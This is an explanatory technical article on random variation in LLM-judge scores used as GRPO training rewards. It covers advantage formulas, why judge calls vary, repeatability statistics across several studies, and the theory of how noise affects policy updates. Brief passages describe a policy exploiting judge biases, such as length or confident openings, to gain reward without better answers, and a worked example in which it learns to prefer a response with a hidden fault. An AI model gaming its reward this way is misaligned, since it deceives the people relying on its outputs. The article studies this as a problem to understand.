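# Random variation in language-model judge scores used as training rewards

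## How a judge's score becomes a reward, and why it varies

In reinforcement learning, a language model answers a question, a scoring procedure gives the answer a number that serves as the reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can produce the score by comparing the final answer with a key or running the code against tests. Medical advice and scientific explanations rarely have such a key, so developers often use a second language model to grade them, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge".

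The policy is the model being trained, a response is a text it produces for scoring, and the judge is the model that scores it. A judge call is one request to the judge. Given the same response and the same instructions, a judge may return a 7 on one call and an 8 on the next. In training, the policy learns from each score as it arrives, so it learns partly from random variation.

### From a prompt to an update

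Most work on this problem uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, uses a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate a response's expected score. GRPO drops that network and compares each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

One step of training runs as follows. The trainer draws a batch of prompts. For each prompt the policy writes several responses, which differ because the policy picks its words partly at random. These responses form a group: *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, while Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, used eight. A scorer then grades every response. In *DeepSeekMath* the scorer was a reward model, a network whose only output is a number. In judge-based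 training, the software pastes the prompt, the response and some grading instructions into a request to the judge and reads the score out of the reply. Next comes the conversion of scores into advantages:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of response i, G is the number of responses in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. The update raises the probability of each token (a word fragment) in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it in responses with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how much one update can gain from changing these probabilities, and a penalty helps keep the policy close to a reference copy. The loop then repeats with new prompts.

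Versions of the formula differ slightly. *FairJudge* (2026) gives a formula for the standard deviation that divides by the number of responses, and the calculation below uses it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of reward errors, adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. It also mentions a variant, Dr. GRPO, that does not divide by the standard deviation.

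If four responses in a group have scores of 8, 7, 5 and 4, their mean is 6. The squared distances from the mean average 2.5, so the standard deviation is 1.58.

| Response | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage | Advantage if C had scored 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 1.26 | 1.00 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| C | 5 | −1 | −0.63 | 0.33 |
| D | 4 | −2 | −1.26 | −1.67 |

Every token of response A gets the same advantage of 1.26, including those in sentences that did not improve its score. Adding two points to all four scores would not change the advantages, because the mean would also rise by two. But if another call on C had returned a 7, the update would reinforce C instead of suppressing it, and the advantages of A, B and D would change even though the judge had not rescored them.

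### What the judge returns

The simplest format is accept or reject, which the trainer codes as 1 or 0. A rating, usually from 1 to 10, allows finer distinctions.

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, often a different list for each prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' setup, the judge returns true or false for each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the true criteria divided by the sum of the positive weights. Negative weights mark things the response should not do. Say a medical rubric gives 5 for the correct dose, 3 for a warning about interactions and −2 for recommending a needless test. Suppose a response gives the correct dose, recommends the needless test and arguably warns about interactions. Its reward is (5 − 2)/(5 + 3) = 0.375 if the judge doesn't credit the warning, and twice as much, 6/8 = 0.75, if it does.

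The judge can check each criterion in a separate call or all of them in one, and it can grade each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false. It can also write a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. Several of these choices affect how much the score varies.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses and picks the better one or declares a tie. A trainer can turn these verdicts into a reward by counting how often a response beats the others in its group, or by checking whether it beats a fixed reference answer. The verdict doesn't show how much better the winner is. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models tested as judges picked winners between answers whose average ratings differed by less than half a point on a ten-point scale.

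### Quality, bias and noise

Whatever the format, the score of response i on call c has three parts:

score_ic = quality_i + bias_i + noise_ic

Quality is what the designer of the training run wants to reward. Judge bias is the error that would remain after averaging the scores from unlimited calls to the same judge with the same prompt. Judge noise is the rest of the error, which changes from call to call and averages to zero.

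The split also applies to judges that only accept or reject a response. Suppose a correct response has quality 1 and the judge accepts it on nine calls out of ten. The average score is 0.9, so the bias is −0.1, and the noise is the variation of the individual scores, each 1 or 0, around that average.

Bias has the subscript i because it can differ between responses. Bias that is the same for every response is severity (or leniency), and subtracting the group mean removes it, as in the example of the added two points. Bias that depends on something the policy can learn to produce, such as length or a confident opening, is exploitable bias, because the policy can use it to earn a higher reward without writing better responses.

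Some papers don't separate these parts. *Learning to Present* (2026), on training models to make slides, writes the reward as the true reward plus a random error with a bell-shaped distribution, and *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) also adds a single random term. This makes the algebra manageable but assumes there is no persistent error.

Suppose a judge scores one response five times and returns 7, 6, 8, 7 and 7. The average is 7 and the standard deviation, dividing by four because these are a sample, is about 0.7. A single call is therefore typically off by about 0.7 points from the judge's own long-run average, while the mean of five independent calls is off by about 0.3 and the mean of a hundred by about 0.07. If careful experts would have given the response a 5, more calls would measure the judge's average more precisely but would not bring it closer to 5. The five scores can't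 reveal this two-point error, since they could have been the same if the experts had said 7 or 9. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) make the same point in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* about reliability, which in the statistical sense means only consistency, so a reliable judge can be wrong every time.

Detecting the bias requires a reference score, a more trusted measure of quality that isn't used in the training reward. Choosing that measure means deciding what counts as an error. Gupta and Joshi point out that a checker accepting a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning makes an error if the designer meant to reward valid reasoning, but not if only the answer mattered.

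Their survey also defines random and systematic error differently. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if, among responses of equal true correctness, it is unrelated to the prompt and the response, and systematic if it depends on a property of the response such as its format. A judge might misread an arbitrary tenth of all responses, always the same tenth. No feature distinguishes those responses, so the policy has nothing to learn from the error, which behaves like random error in the survey's sense. However, averaging repeated calls would never remove it, so it is bias by the definitions above, even though the policy cannot exploit it.

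### Why two identical calls differ

The most obvious source of variation is sampling. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software draws one. Raising the temperature setting makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Suppose a judge puts 50% on the score 7, 30% on 8 and 20% on 6. At temperature 1 its scores will vary much as in the example of five calls, and at temperature 0 it should return 7 every time. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports that the typical standard deviation of five repeat scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1.

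Setting the temperature to 0 makes the score repeatable, but it only hides the judge's uncertainty between 7 and 8. Fixing the seed, the starting number of the random generator, has a similar effect because it repeats the first draw each time, lucky or not. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call this "fixed randomness" and apply the term to temperature 0 as well, though it is a little loose there because greedy decoding picks the most likely token without a random draw. Storing scores for reuse, as *Learning to Present* does for identical inputs, also repeats a single draw. A consistency test on any of these setups can return a perfect result however large the error in the score.

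A second source of variation is the judge's own reasoning. Many judges write a critique before they give the score, and every token of that critique is sampled. On one call the judge may write early on that a dosage is missing, and on another it may leave this out and praise the structure. The score then depends on what it has written. When Zhang and colleagues sent fixed responses to the same judge five times, verdicts without a critique were the most repeatable, but verdicts followed by a critique had the highest accuracy in five of the eight settings.

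#### Variation at temperature 0

Greedy decoding often gives different text on repeated runs, though in theory it should give the same text every time. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists judge workflows among the systems that wrongly rely on identical output. The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1.

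Two identical calls can add the same numbers in different orders, which *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes to the scheduling of parallel threads on a graphics processor. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* disputes that explanation with strong evidence. The same matrix multiplication, run a thousand times on such a processor, gave bit-identical results every time. The order changes because a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a response's score can depend very slightly on how many other people are using the server.

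The slight difference matters when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run on the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two texts diverge after the first differing token. With greedy decoding, one small reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. These models were solving problems rather than grading, but a judge that writes a long critique runs the same risk. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) names another possible cause in hosted models, mixture-of-experts routing, in which different parts of the network handle different tokens. In Yagubyan's tests, both judges still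 reversed some of their verdicts at temperature 0.

Sampling and rounding need separate fixes. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls the random draw, while fixing the rounding requires software whose arithmetic does not depend on the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such software, with a seed for each request and an average slowdown of about 34%. Yuan and colleagues got nearly identical results across their machines by computing in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision. Trainers who run the judge on their own machines can fix both sampling and rounding, but those who rent a judge over the internet are usually limited to the options the provider offers.

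#### Wording and order

Unlike the sources of variation described so far, the wording of the judge prompt can't make two identical calls return different scores. But changing the wording can change the result, even when the meaning stays the same. Two templates with the same meaning produced different majority winners in 5 of the 20 cases that Yagubyan tried. Whether this effect is bias or noise depends on how the trainer chooses the wording. Suppose one wording gives responses with bullet points half a point more than another would. A training run that always uses the first wording adds that half point every time, which is bias. The difference becomes noise if the trainer picks one of the two wordings at random for each call, and averaging over calls then shrinks the variation.

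Answer order in pairwise comparisons works the same way. If the judge favours whichever answer comes first, a fixed order produces bias and a random order produces noise. Yagubyan shuffled the order between trials, so the flip rates in that study combine the effects of order and sampling. The random term in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* similarly represents score changes when the same content is presented differently. In a training run with one fixed presentation, much of that variation would become bias.

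Generalizability theory, a branch of statistics for estimating how well a score obtained under one set of conditions carries over to others, formalizes this. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to language models that rate the writing of second-language learners, treating prompts, judge models and repeated runs as separate sources of variance. With one prompt and one model, their effects on a given response recur in every run, so agreement between runs supports conclusions only about that prompt and that model. The theory also separates effects that shift all scores together from effects that reorder responses. For GRPO with a single judge and a single prompt, the reordering effects matter more, because subtracting the group mean removes the common shift.

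### Disagreement between judges, and spread within a group

Different judges often give the same response different scores, and these systematic differences are easy to mistake for noise. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) splits a benchmark score into the tested model's average, effects of the scenario and the particular response, a constant offset for each judge, and a residual. Adding scenarios and responses shrinks the scenario, response and residual terms but not the judge's offset, so a judge that is half a point too lenient stays that way however many responses it scores. Only adding other judges can reduce this bias, and only partly, because the paper measures offsets against the average of its five judges, and any bias all five share is hidden in that average. Each judge scored each response only once, so the residual mixes call-to-call variation with each judge's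 particular reaction to a particular response.

Rerunning a judge can separate its random variation from differences between judges. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran one judge ten times and also compared three judges. The standard deviation between judges was roughly two to four times the standard deviation between reruns.

In GRPO, a judge's offset cancels if that judge scores the whole group. If four different judges each score one of a group's four responses, the response scored by the lenient judge gets a higher advantage even if it is no better than the others. Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating judges for benchmarks, where the aim is a fair average, but rotating them within a group would turn a harmless offset into an error in the comparison.

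Training also needs variation in quality among the responses in a group. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that a judge that gives every response in a group the same score adds nothing to their ranking, and if the reward consists of that score alone, every advantage is zero. Zhang and colleagues measured how often rewards tied over the first 80 steps of training, using a judge that wrote a critique before giving true-or-false rubric verdicts. Depending on the setting, 26% to 38% of response pairs had tied rewards, and in 3% to 8% of groups every response had the same reward. With bare verdicts, the share of uniform groups reached 39% in one medical setting. Bare verdicts were also the most repeatable format in their tests, so a judge can score consistently and still give the policy little to learn from.

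Some training recipes, such as DAPO, which Gupta and Joshi cite, discard groups in which every response gets the same score. Because this filter depends only on scores, it would keep a group of four equally good responses scored 7, 7, 7 and 8, and the update would favour the fourth purely because of noise.

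## Repeated scoring of the same response: how inconsistent judges are

The direct way to measure judge noise is to have the same judge score the same response several times and compare the scores. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) did this with two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which each scored 300 short answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%.

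The scores rarely changed, but those that did must have changed a lot. Tiwari also gives the standard deviation of each answer's three scores, averaged over all 300 answers, and for LLaMA it is 0.277 points. About 292 answers got the same score all three times, so the other eight must have had an average standard deviation of about 10 points. If two of the three scores agreed and the third did not, the third was typically about 22 points away. For Qwen, the same arithmetic gives about 23 answers with an average standard deviation of 5 points. In training, noise like this would badly distort a few groups and leave most unaffected.

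### Agreement beyond chance

The share of identical verdicts can also mislead when a judge has few options. Suppose a judge labels summaries as accurate or inaccurate and chooses "accurate" 95% of the time. Two runs that had nothing to do with each other would still agree on 90.5% of the summaries (0.95² + 0.05²). Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic from content analysis, corrects for this:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

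D_o is the average disagreement between two scores of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between two scores picked at random from the whole set. Alpha is 1 when scores repeat perfectly and 0 when agreement is at chance level. If the runs in the example agreed on 90% of the summaries, D_o would be 0.10 and D_e 0.095, so alpha would be about −0.05. If the judge used both labels equally often, D_e would be 0.5, and the same 90% agreement would give an alpha of 0.8, the usual threshold for good agreement. For ordered ratings, a gap between 1 and 5 counts as a larger disagreement than a gap between 4 and 5.

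Haldar and Hockenmaier (*Rating Roulette*, 2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each at temperature 0.6. On SummaC, where the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source article, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two chatbot conversations or declares a tie, alpha was lower for all three, at 0.265, 0.507 and 0.563 respectively. Qwen3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3% of the MT-Bench items.

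In their third benchmark, SummEval, judges rate four qualities of a summary from 1 to 5. DeepSeek and Qwen3 rated coherence and factual consistency quite repeatably, but alpha was low for fluency with all three judges. This may be because nearly all the summaries are fluent and get a 4 or a 5, which makes D_e so small that a little wavering between 4 and 5 brings alpha close to zero.

Adding solved examples to the prompt, or asking the judge to reason step by step, changed alpha on SummaC by less than 0.02. Making up to ten runs instead of three didn't change it much either. This is expected, because alpha measures how well two single runs agree, and more runs only make the estimate of that agreement more precise.

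Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, got a very different result on MT-Bench. They ran 16 judges three to five times per item, and alpha averaged 0.943. It averaged 0.911 on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark whose items have objectively correct answers. They ran the judges at temperature 0 and switched off reasoning for several models that have it built in. The judges were also mostly different models, so the comparison with *Rating Roulette* isn't clean. But the most repeatable judge in their study was Qwen 3 8B, with an alpha of 0.992, while the larger Qwen3-32B had an alpha of only 0.563 in *Rating Roulette*. Decoding settings are a likelier cause of that gap than model quality.

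### Noise compared with the spread of scores

For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in single scores that comes from stable differences between items:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between repeat scores)

Yagubyan took 29 questions with two good answers each and collected 50 ratings of every answer at temperature 1, on a scale from 1 to 10. The intraclass correlation was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, and the typical standard deviation of repeat ratings was about 0.60 points.

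A much larger study found more repeatable scores. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, treated twelve language models as if they were human examiners and fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. The study made 110,571 calls. The judges, from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen, scored 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays from 0 to 1,000 and 1,400 English school essays on other scales, generally three times each at temperature 0.7. Sunkavalli measured repeatability with the dependability coefficient:

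φ(k) = σ²_essay / (σ²_essay + σ²_repeat / k)

Here σ²_essay is the variance between essays, σ²_repeat is the variance between repeat scores of one essay by one judge, and k is the number of calls averaged. For a single call, φ is the same ratio as the ICC above. On the Brazilian essays, nine judges reached a φ of at least 0.80 with one call, and the other three, all Amazon models, needed two.

Because every judge scored every Brazilian essay, Sunkavalli could split the variation in scores by source:

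| Source of variation | Variance | Standard deviation (points) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays on the same topic | 13,716 | 117 | 56.7% |
| Judge severity | 4,048 | 64 | 16.7% |
| Judge's reaction to a particular essay | 3,471 | 59 | 14.3% |
| Repeat calls | 1,877 | 43 | 7.8% |
| Topic | 836 | 29 | 3.5% |
| Judge's reaction to a topic | 245 | 16 | 1.0% |

Severity was by far the larger problem for anyone who needs the score itself. On average, the most lenient judge scored 30 points above the human reference and the harshest scored 189 points below it. On the English essays, the judges' severity varied by 15% to 33% of the score range, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. However, a constant offset like this cancels out in GRPO.

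A judge's reaction to a particular essay, however, changes the order of the essays and stays the same on every call. Its variance was 3,471, almost twice the 1,877 from repeat calls. Averaging three calls would cut the repeat variance to 626 but leave the variance from these reactions unchanged. The 3,471 understates the persistent error, because this way of splitting the variance, like the one by Zhu and colleagues, can't show a mistake that all the judges share.

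The rerun test in *MÖVE* shows a similar pattern with a hosted judge. GPT-4o mini ran at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, but its ten scores for the same item still had a standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the metric, on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation between the three judges was 0.100 to 0.221, partly because some judges were more severe. On faithfulness to the source text, Mistral-Large-3 gave an average score of 0.898 and GPT-4o mini 0.823. The judges also ranked the items differently, with rank correlations between them averaging only 0.43 to 0.68.

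### Why the results differ

| Study | What the judge did | Temperature | Scores per item | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Labelled summaries | 0.6 | 3 | Alpha 0.33 to 0.79 |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Compared conversations | 0.6 | 3 | Alpha 0.27 to 0.56 |
| Norman and colleagues | Compared conversations | 0 | 3 to 5 | Average alpha 0.94 |
| Yagubyan | Rated good answers, 1–10 | 1 | 50 | ICC 0.58 and 0.77 |
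| Sunkavalli | Scored essays, 0–1,000 | 0.7 | 3 | φ(1) at least 0.80 for 9 of 12 judges |
| *MÖVE* | Scored answers and summaries, 0–1 | 0 | 10 | Standard deviation 0.04 to 0.05 |
| Tiwari | Scored short answers, 0–100 | Not given | 3 | 92% and 97% identical |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of statistic. A judge can give identical scores almost every time and still have a modest alpha if it gives nearly every item the same score. Standard deviations are easier to compare, and for repeat scores they were about 4% of the scale in the essay study, about 5% in *MÖVE* and nearly 7% in Yagubyan's ratings. The essay study looks far more favourable when noise is divided by the spread between items, because its essays differed so much in quality.

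How a judge produces its score also matters. Sunkavalli's judges could write at most 100 tokens and returned only the numbers, so they could not write a critique that might vary between calls. The Brazilian total was also a sum of five separate marks, which lets some random errors cancel. Haldar and Hockenmaier's prompt for MT-Bench asked for an explanation before the verdict, and two of their three judges were reasoning models. The judges then had to give the verdict in a single word, so they could not express a slight preference.

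The same judge can also be more consistent on some tasks than on others. Yagubyan also asked the judges 50 times per question which of the two answers was better, and measured the flip rate, the share of verdicts that differed from the most common one. The flip rate averaged about 14% for both judges. The median question had a flip rate of 4% with GPT-4o-mini and 6% with GPT-4.1-mini, but eight of the 29 questions exceeded 20%. Knowledge questions stayed below 5% with both judges. Coding questions had a rate of 39% with GPT-4o-mini and 22% with GPT-4.1-mini, while reasoning questions had a rate of 11% with GPT-4o-mini and 32% with GPT-4.1-mini. These figures are rough because each category had only two to four questions, but they suggest that a judge's noise on one kind of task is a poor predictor of its noise on another.

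Judges are more consistent when the criterion is clear. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty had three small judges pick the best of five answers to each of 55 questions, and repeated this 100 times. They measured consistency with McDonald's omega, which estimates how much of the variation in verdicts reflects something the repeats have in common. Above temperature 0, omega ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. It was about 0.99 when the same judges only had to mark an answer right or wrong, with the correct answer in the prompt. Omega describes all the repeats taken together, so these values can't be compared with the alphas in the table.

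In a comparison relevant to training, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty also found that omega was lower on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, than on BIG-Bench Hard for every judge at every temperature above 0. All five answers were usually correct on SQuAD, while most were usually wrong on BIG-Bench Hard. They attribute the lower omega to the difficulty of choosing among several correct answers. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, but the explanation fits Yagubyan's results, where the answers were close in quality and the verdicts often flipped.

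### What temperature 0 fixes

Several of these studies ran the same judge with and without sampling. In Yagubyan's comparisons, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 13.9% to 7.9%. One question still had a flip rate of 50%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's servers, but the shuffled order of the answers could also have caused them.

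Sunkavalli's essay scores don't have that complication. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeat calls, depending on the judge. The judges' average severity changed by at most 9 points in 1,000, so a trainer could have used temperature 0 to make their scores more consistent without making them noticeably harsher or more lenient.

The effect on accuracy is small as well. Haldar and Hockenmaier checked the SummaC labels against human ones, using balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent summaries:

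| Judge | Average single run | Standard deviation between runs | Sampling off | Majority of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1 | 2.06 | 58.4 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8 | 0.50 | 69.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3 | 79.4 | 0.32 | 79.2 | 80.6 |

They conclude that turning sampling off hurts performance. But the losses compared with a single sampled run are no larger than the ordinary variation between runs, so it is safer to conclude that turning sampling off did not improve accuracy. The majority vote did better with all three judges, and it needs runs that can differ, since three identical runs would return the same label.

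Temperature 0 can turn an occasional mistake into a consistent bias. For example, a judge that replies with only a number might put 40% probability on a score of 8 for response A, 30% on 7 and 30% on 5, which averages 6.8. For response B, it might put 60% on 7 and 40% on 8, which averages 7.4. At temperature 0, this judge gives A an 8 and B a 7 on every call, so it always ranks A first even though B has the higher average. At temperature 1, a single pair of calls could also put A first, but averaging enough calls would put B first.

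A judge's average score for a response can still be far from human ratings. In Tiwari's study, LLaMA's scores were more repeatable than Qwen's, but they correlated less with human ratings (0.275 against 0.340) and were on average 23 points too high, against 9.5 for Qwen. Disagreement among the nine human raters can't explain this, because the average correlation between any two of them was 0.967.

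The human scores in the essay study are less reliable. The scores for the Brazilian essays came from online correction platforms, with no second rating to check them, and all twelve judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with them. Noise in the human scores probably explains some of this low correlation. Each English essay had two trained raters. The best judges reached correlations of 0.51 to 0.69 with one rater, while the other rater reached 0.62 to 0.77. On three of the four English essay sets, even the best judge's errors were larger than the differences between the two raters, although its score was an average of three calls.

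Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair of answers in both orders, which exposed a position bias that repetition in a fixed order could never reveal. With an unbiased judge, each position would win half the time, but with Qwen 3 8B one position won about 69% of the time. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study and also had the largest position bias, a combination they call a "consistency–bias paradox". Gemini 2.5 Flash had a milder form of it. But high repeatability is weak evidence of either a large or a small bias, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was also highly repeatable, with an alpha of 0.977 on MT-Bench, and it had a small position bias and one of the best records on JudgeBench.

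### From fixed texts to a training group

All of these studies scored fixed texts, mostly from mixed sources, such as essays by hundreds of students or answers by different models. The responses in a training group come from one policy answering one prompt, so they usually differ less in quality. Because alpha, the ICC and φ all compare noise with the spread of the items, the same judge can look reliable on a benchmark and unreliable in training.

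Sunkavalli's variances give an idea of the size of this effect. With an essay variance of 13,716 and a repeat variance of 1,877, φ(1) is 0.88. If the responses in a group had a standard deviation a third as large, about 39 points instead of 117, the variance between them would be 1,524, and φ(1) would fall to 0.45 even though the judge was no noisier. Averaging nine calls per response would bring φ back to 0.88. This calculation assumes that the noise stays the same when the texts are more alike, which none of these studies tested.

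Repeat calls over a short period also do not detect changes in the judge itself. Sunkavalli compared successive versions of hosted models and found that average severity shifted by up to 133 points. One model became unavailable during the study. A training run that lasts for weeks could run into the same problem. If the same version scored all the responses in a group, most of a sudden shift would cancel within that group.

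Yagubyan's answers are the most like a training group, because each pair answers the same question and both answers are good. But the ICC is calculated across 29 questions, so it includes differences between questions, which GRPO doesn't use. The average gap between the two answers to a question was 0.19 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 with GPT-4.1-mini, well below the noise of 0.60. Both answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left little room for a larger gap. If the noise is normally distributed, one rating of each answer would put a pair with a true gap of 0.36 in the wrong order about a third of the time, and a pair with a gap of 0.19 about 41% of the time. Two different models wrote the answers, and samples from a single policy could be closer still. Measuring that requires scoring the policy's own responses repeatedly, as some of the training experiments discussed later do.

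## What theory says random error does to a policy update

If the advantage is simply the score minus the group mean, judge noise that has a mean of zero and is independent across responses does not change the expected gradient. The errors push the policy in random directions and tend to cancel over many updates.

A single update can still be badly wrong. Noise makes the gradient more variable and gives some responses an advantage of the wrong sign. If the trainer divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, noise also changes their size.

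### Gradient variance

Let s_i be the direction in which the policy's parameters would have to move to make response i more likely (the gradient of its log-probability). Without division by the standard deviation, a group of G responses contributes the gradient

g = (1/G) Σ (r_i − mean(r)) s_i

If each score contains noise e_i, the gradient changes by

(1/G) Σ e_i (s_i − mean(s))

Each e_i averages to zero, so this term does too. Its variance is σ²_noise / G times the average squared distance of the s_i from their mean. Doubling σ_noise therefore quadruples the extra variance. Averaging the scores from k independent judge calls per response divides it by k, and larger groups or more prompts per batch also reduce it.

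The gradient would vary somewhat even with perfect scores, because the responses are a random sample. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) compare this variation to genetic drift, the random change of gene frequencies in a small population, in *Rate or Fate?* They find that the fluctuations are inversely proportional to the square root of the group size. If judge noise has the same standard deviation as true quality within the group, it roughly doubles the variance of the gradient, and the trainer needs about twice as many groups for the same precision. Averaging four judge calls per response leaves the variance only about 25% higher than with perfect scores.

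### The sign of an advantage

Suppose a judge scores a group of 8 responses, and the responses' true quality and the judge's noise each have a standard deviation of 1 point. If one response is a point better than the group mean but noise pushes its score below the mean score, the update will still suppress it.

The error in the response's score relative to the group mean is its own error minus the group's mean error. The response makes up an eighth of the group, so its own error has weight 7/8 and each of the other seven errors has weight −1/8. The variance of the difference is (7/8)² + 7 × (1/8)² = 7/8, and its standard deviation is 0.935. The one-point lead therefore equals 1.07 standard deviations. With normally distributed noise, the response gets the right sign 86% of the time. Averaging four calls halves the standard deviation of the noise, so the lead equals 2.14 standard deviations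 and the probability rises to 98%.

These results agree with the general formula in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*:

P(correct sign) = Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and SNR is the variance of true quality within the group divided by the variance of the noise. One call gives an SNR of 1 and four calls give 4, so for G = 8 the formula yields Φ(1.07) and Φ(2.14).

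The formula describes a response exactly one standard deviation from the mean. Most responses are closer, and noise flips their signs more easily:

| Calls averaged | One point from the mean | Half a point from the mean | Average over all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 70% | 75% |
| 2 | 93% | 78% | 80% |
| 4 | 98% | 86% | 85% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 93% | 89% |

The last column assumes that quality is normally distributed. With one judge call, a quarter of all advantages have the wrong sign. This is less harmful than it sounds, because the errors occur mostly for responses near the mean, whose correct advantages are small.

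Noise as large as the spread in quality is plausible. In the earlier calculation from Sunkavalli's essay scores, the noise was 43 points and the hypothetical training group had a standard deviation of 39. With one judge call, a response 39 points above the mean of such a group would get the right sign about 83% of the time. The shape of the noise also matters. A judge like Tiwari's LLaMA judge, which rarely changed its score but changed it a lot when it did, would flip fewer signs than the formula gives for the same standard deviation.

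### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which includes the noise. In a large group, this multiplies the average advantage of each response by about

σ_quality / √(σ²_quality + σ²_noise)

This is the square root of the ICC from the previous section, calculated within the group. In the worked example it is 1/√2, so the response one point above the mean gets an average advantage of about 0.71 instead of 1. With four calls it gets 0.89.

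The reduction differs between prompts, so a trainer cannot fully offset it by raising the learning rate. With the same one-point noise, a group of responses whose quality has a standard deviation of 2 points keeps 89% of its true advantages, while a group with a standard deviation of half a point keeps only 45%. The advantages in both groups are equally large overall, so noise makes up more of them in the second group.

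In the extreme case, all the responses are equally good, as in the earlier group with scores of 7, 7, 7 and 8. The response that scored 8 by chance gets an advantage of 1.73, and the others get −0.58. Scores of 7, 7, 7 and 7.01 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the error. Some trainers add a small constant to the denominator, but it is typically about a millionth, which is too small to prevent this.

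Averaging more judge calls doesn't shrink these advantages either, and it can make them more common. Suppose a judge scores eight equally good responses, giving each a 7 with 90% probability and an 8 with 10%. With one call per response, all eight scores tie in 43% of groups, and the policy correctly learns nothing from those groups. With the mean of four calls, only about 3% of groups tie, and noise produces full-sized advantages in the other 97%. These advantages favour no response on average, but they add variance to the gradient. Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, keeps them in proportion to the noise.

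Division can also turn zero-mean noise into bias. Suppose three responses always score 7. A fourth has a fault that the judge misses on three calls out of four, and it scores 8 when the judge misses the fault and 4 when the judge catches it. Its average score is also 7, so without division its average advantage would be zero. With division, its advantage is 1.73 when it scores 8 and −1.73 when it scores 4, and any other score below 7 would also give −1.73. Its average advantage is therefore +0.87, and the policy learns to prefer the response with the hidden fault. Averaging four judge calls per response reduces this bias to about 0.09.

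### Judges that accept or reject

For accept-or-reject judges, one number summarizes much of the effect. J is the true-positive rate (the share of correct responses that the judge accepts) minus the false-positive rate (the share of wrong responses that it accepts). If errors depend only on whether the response is correct, the expected reward is

E[reward] = FPR + J × correct

where "correct" is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. As Gupta and Joshi explain, the false-positive rate is the same for every response, so subtracting the group mean removes it. The remaining signal is the true one multiplied by J. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that without division by the standard deviation, the expected gradient is exactly J times the gradient under a perfect judge.

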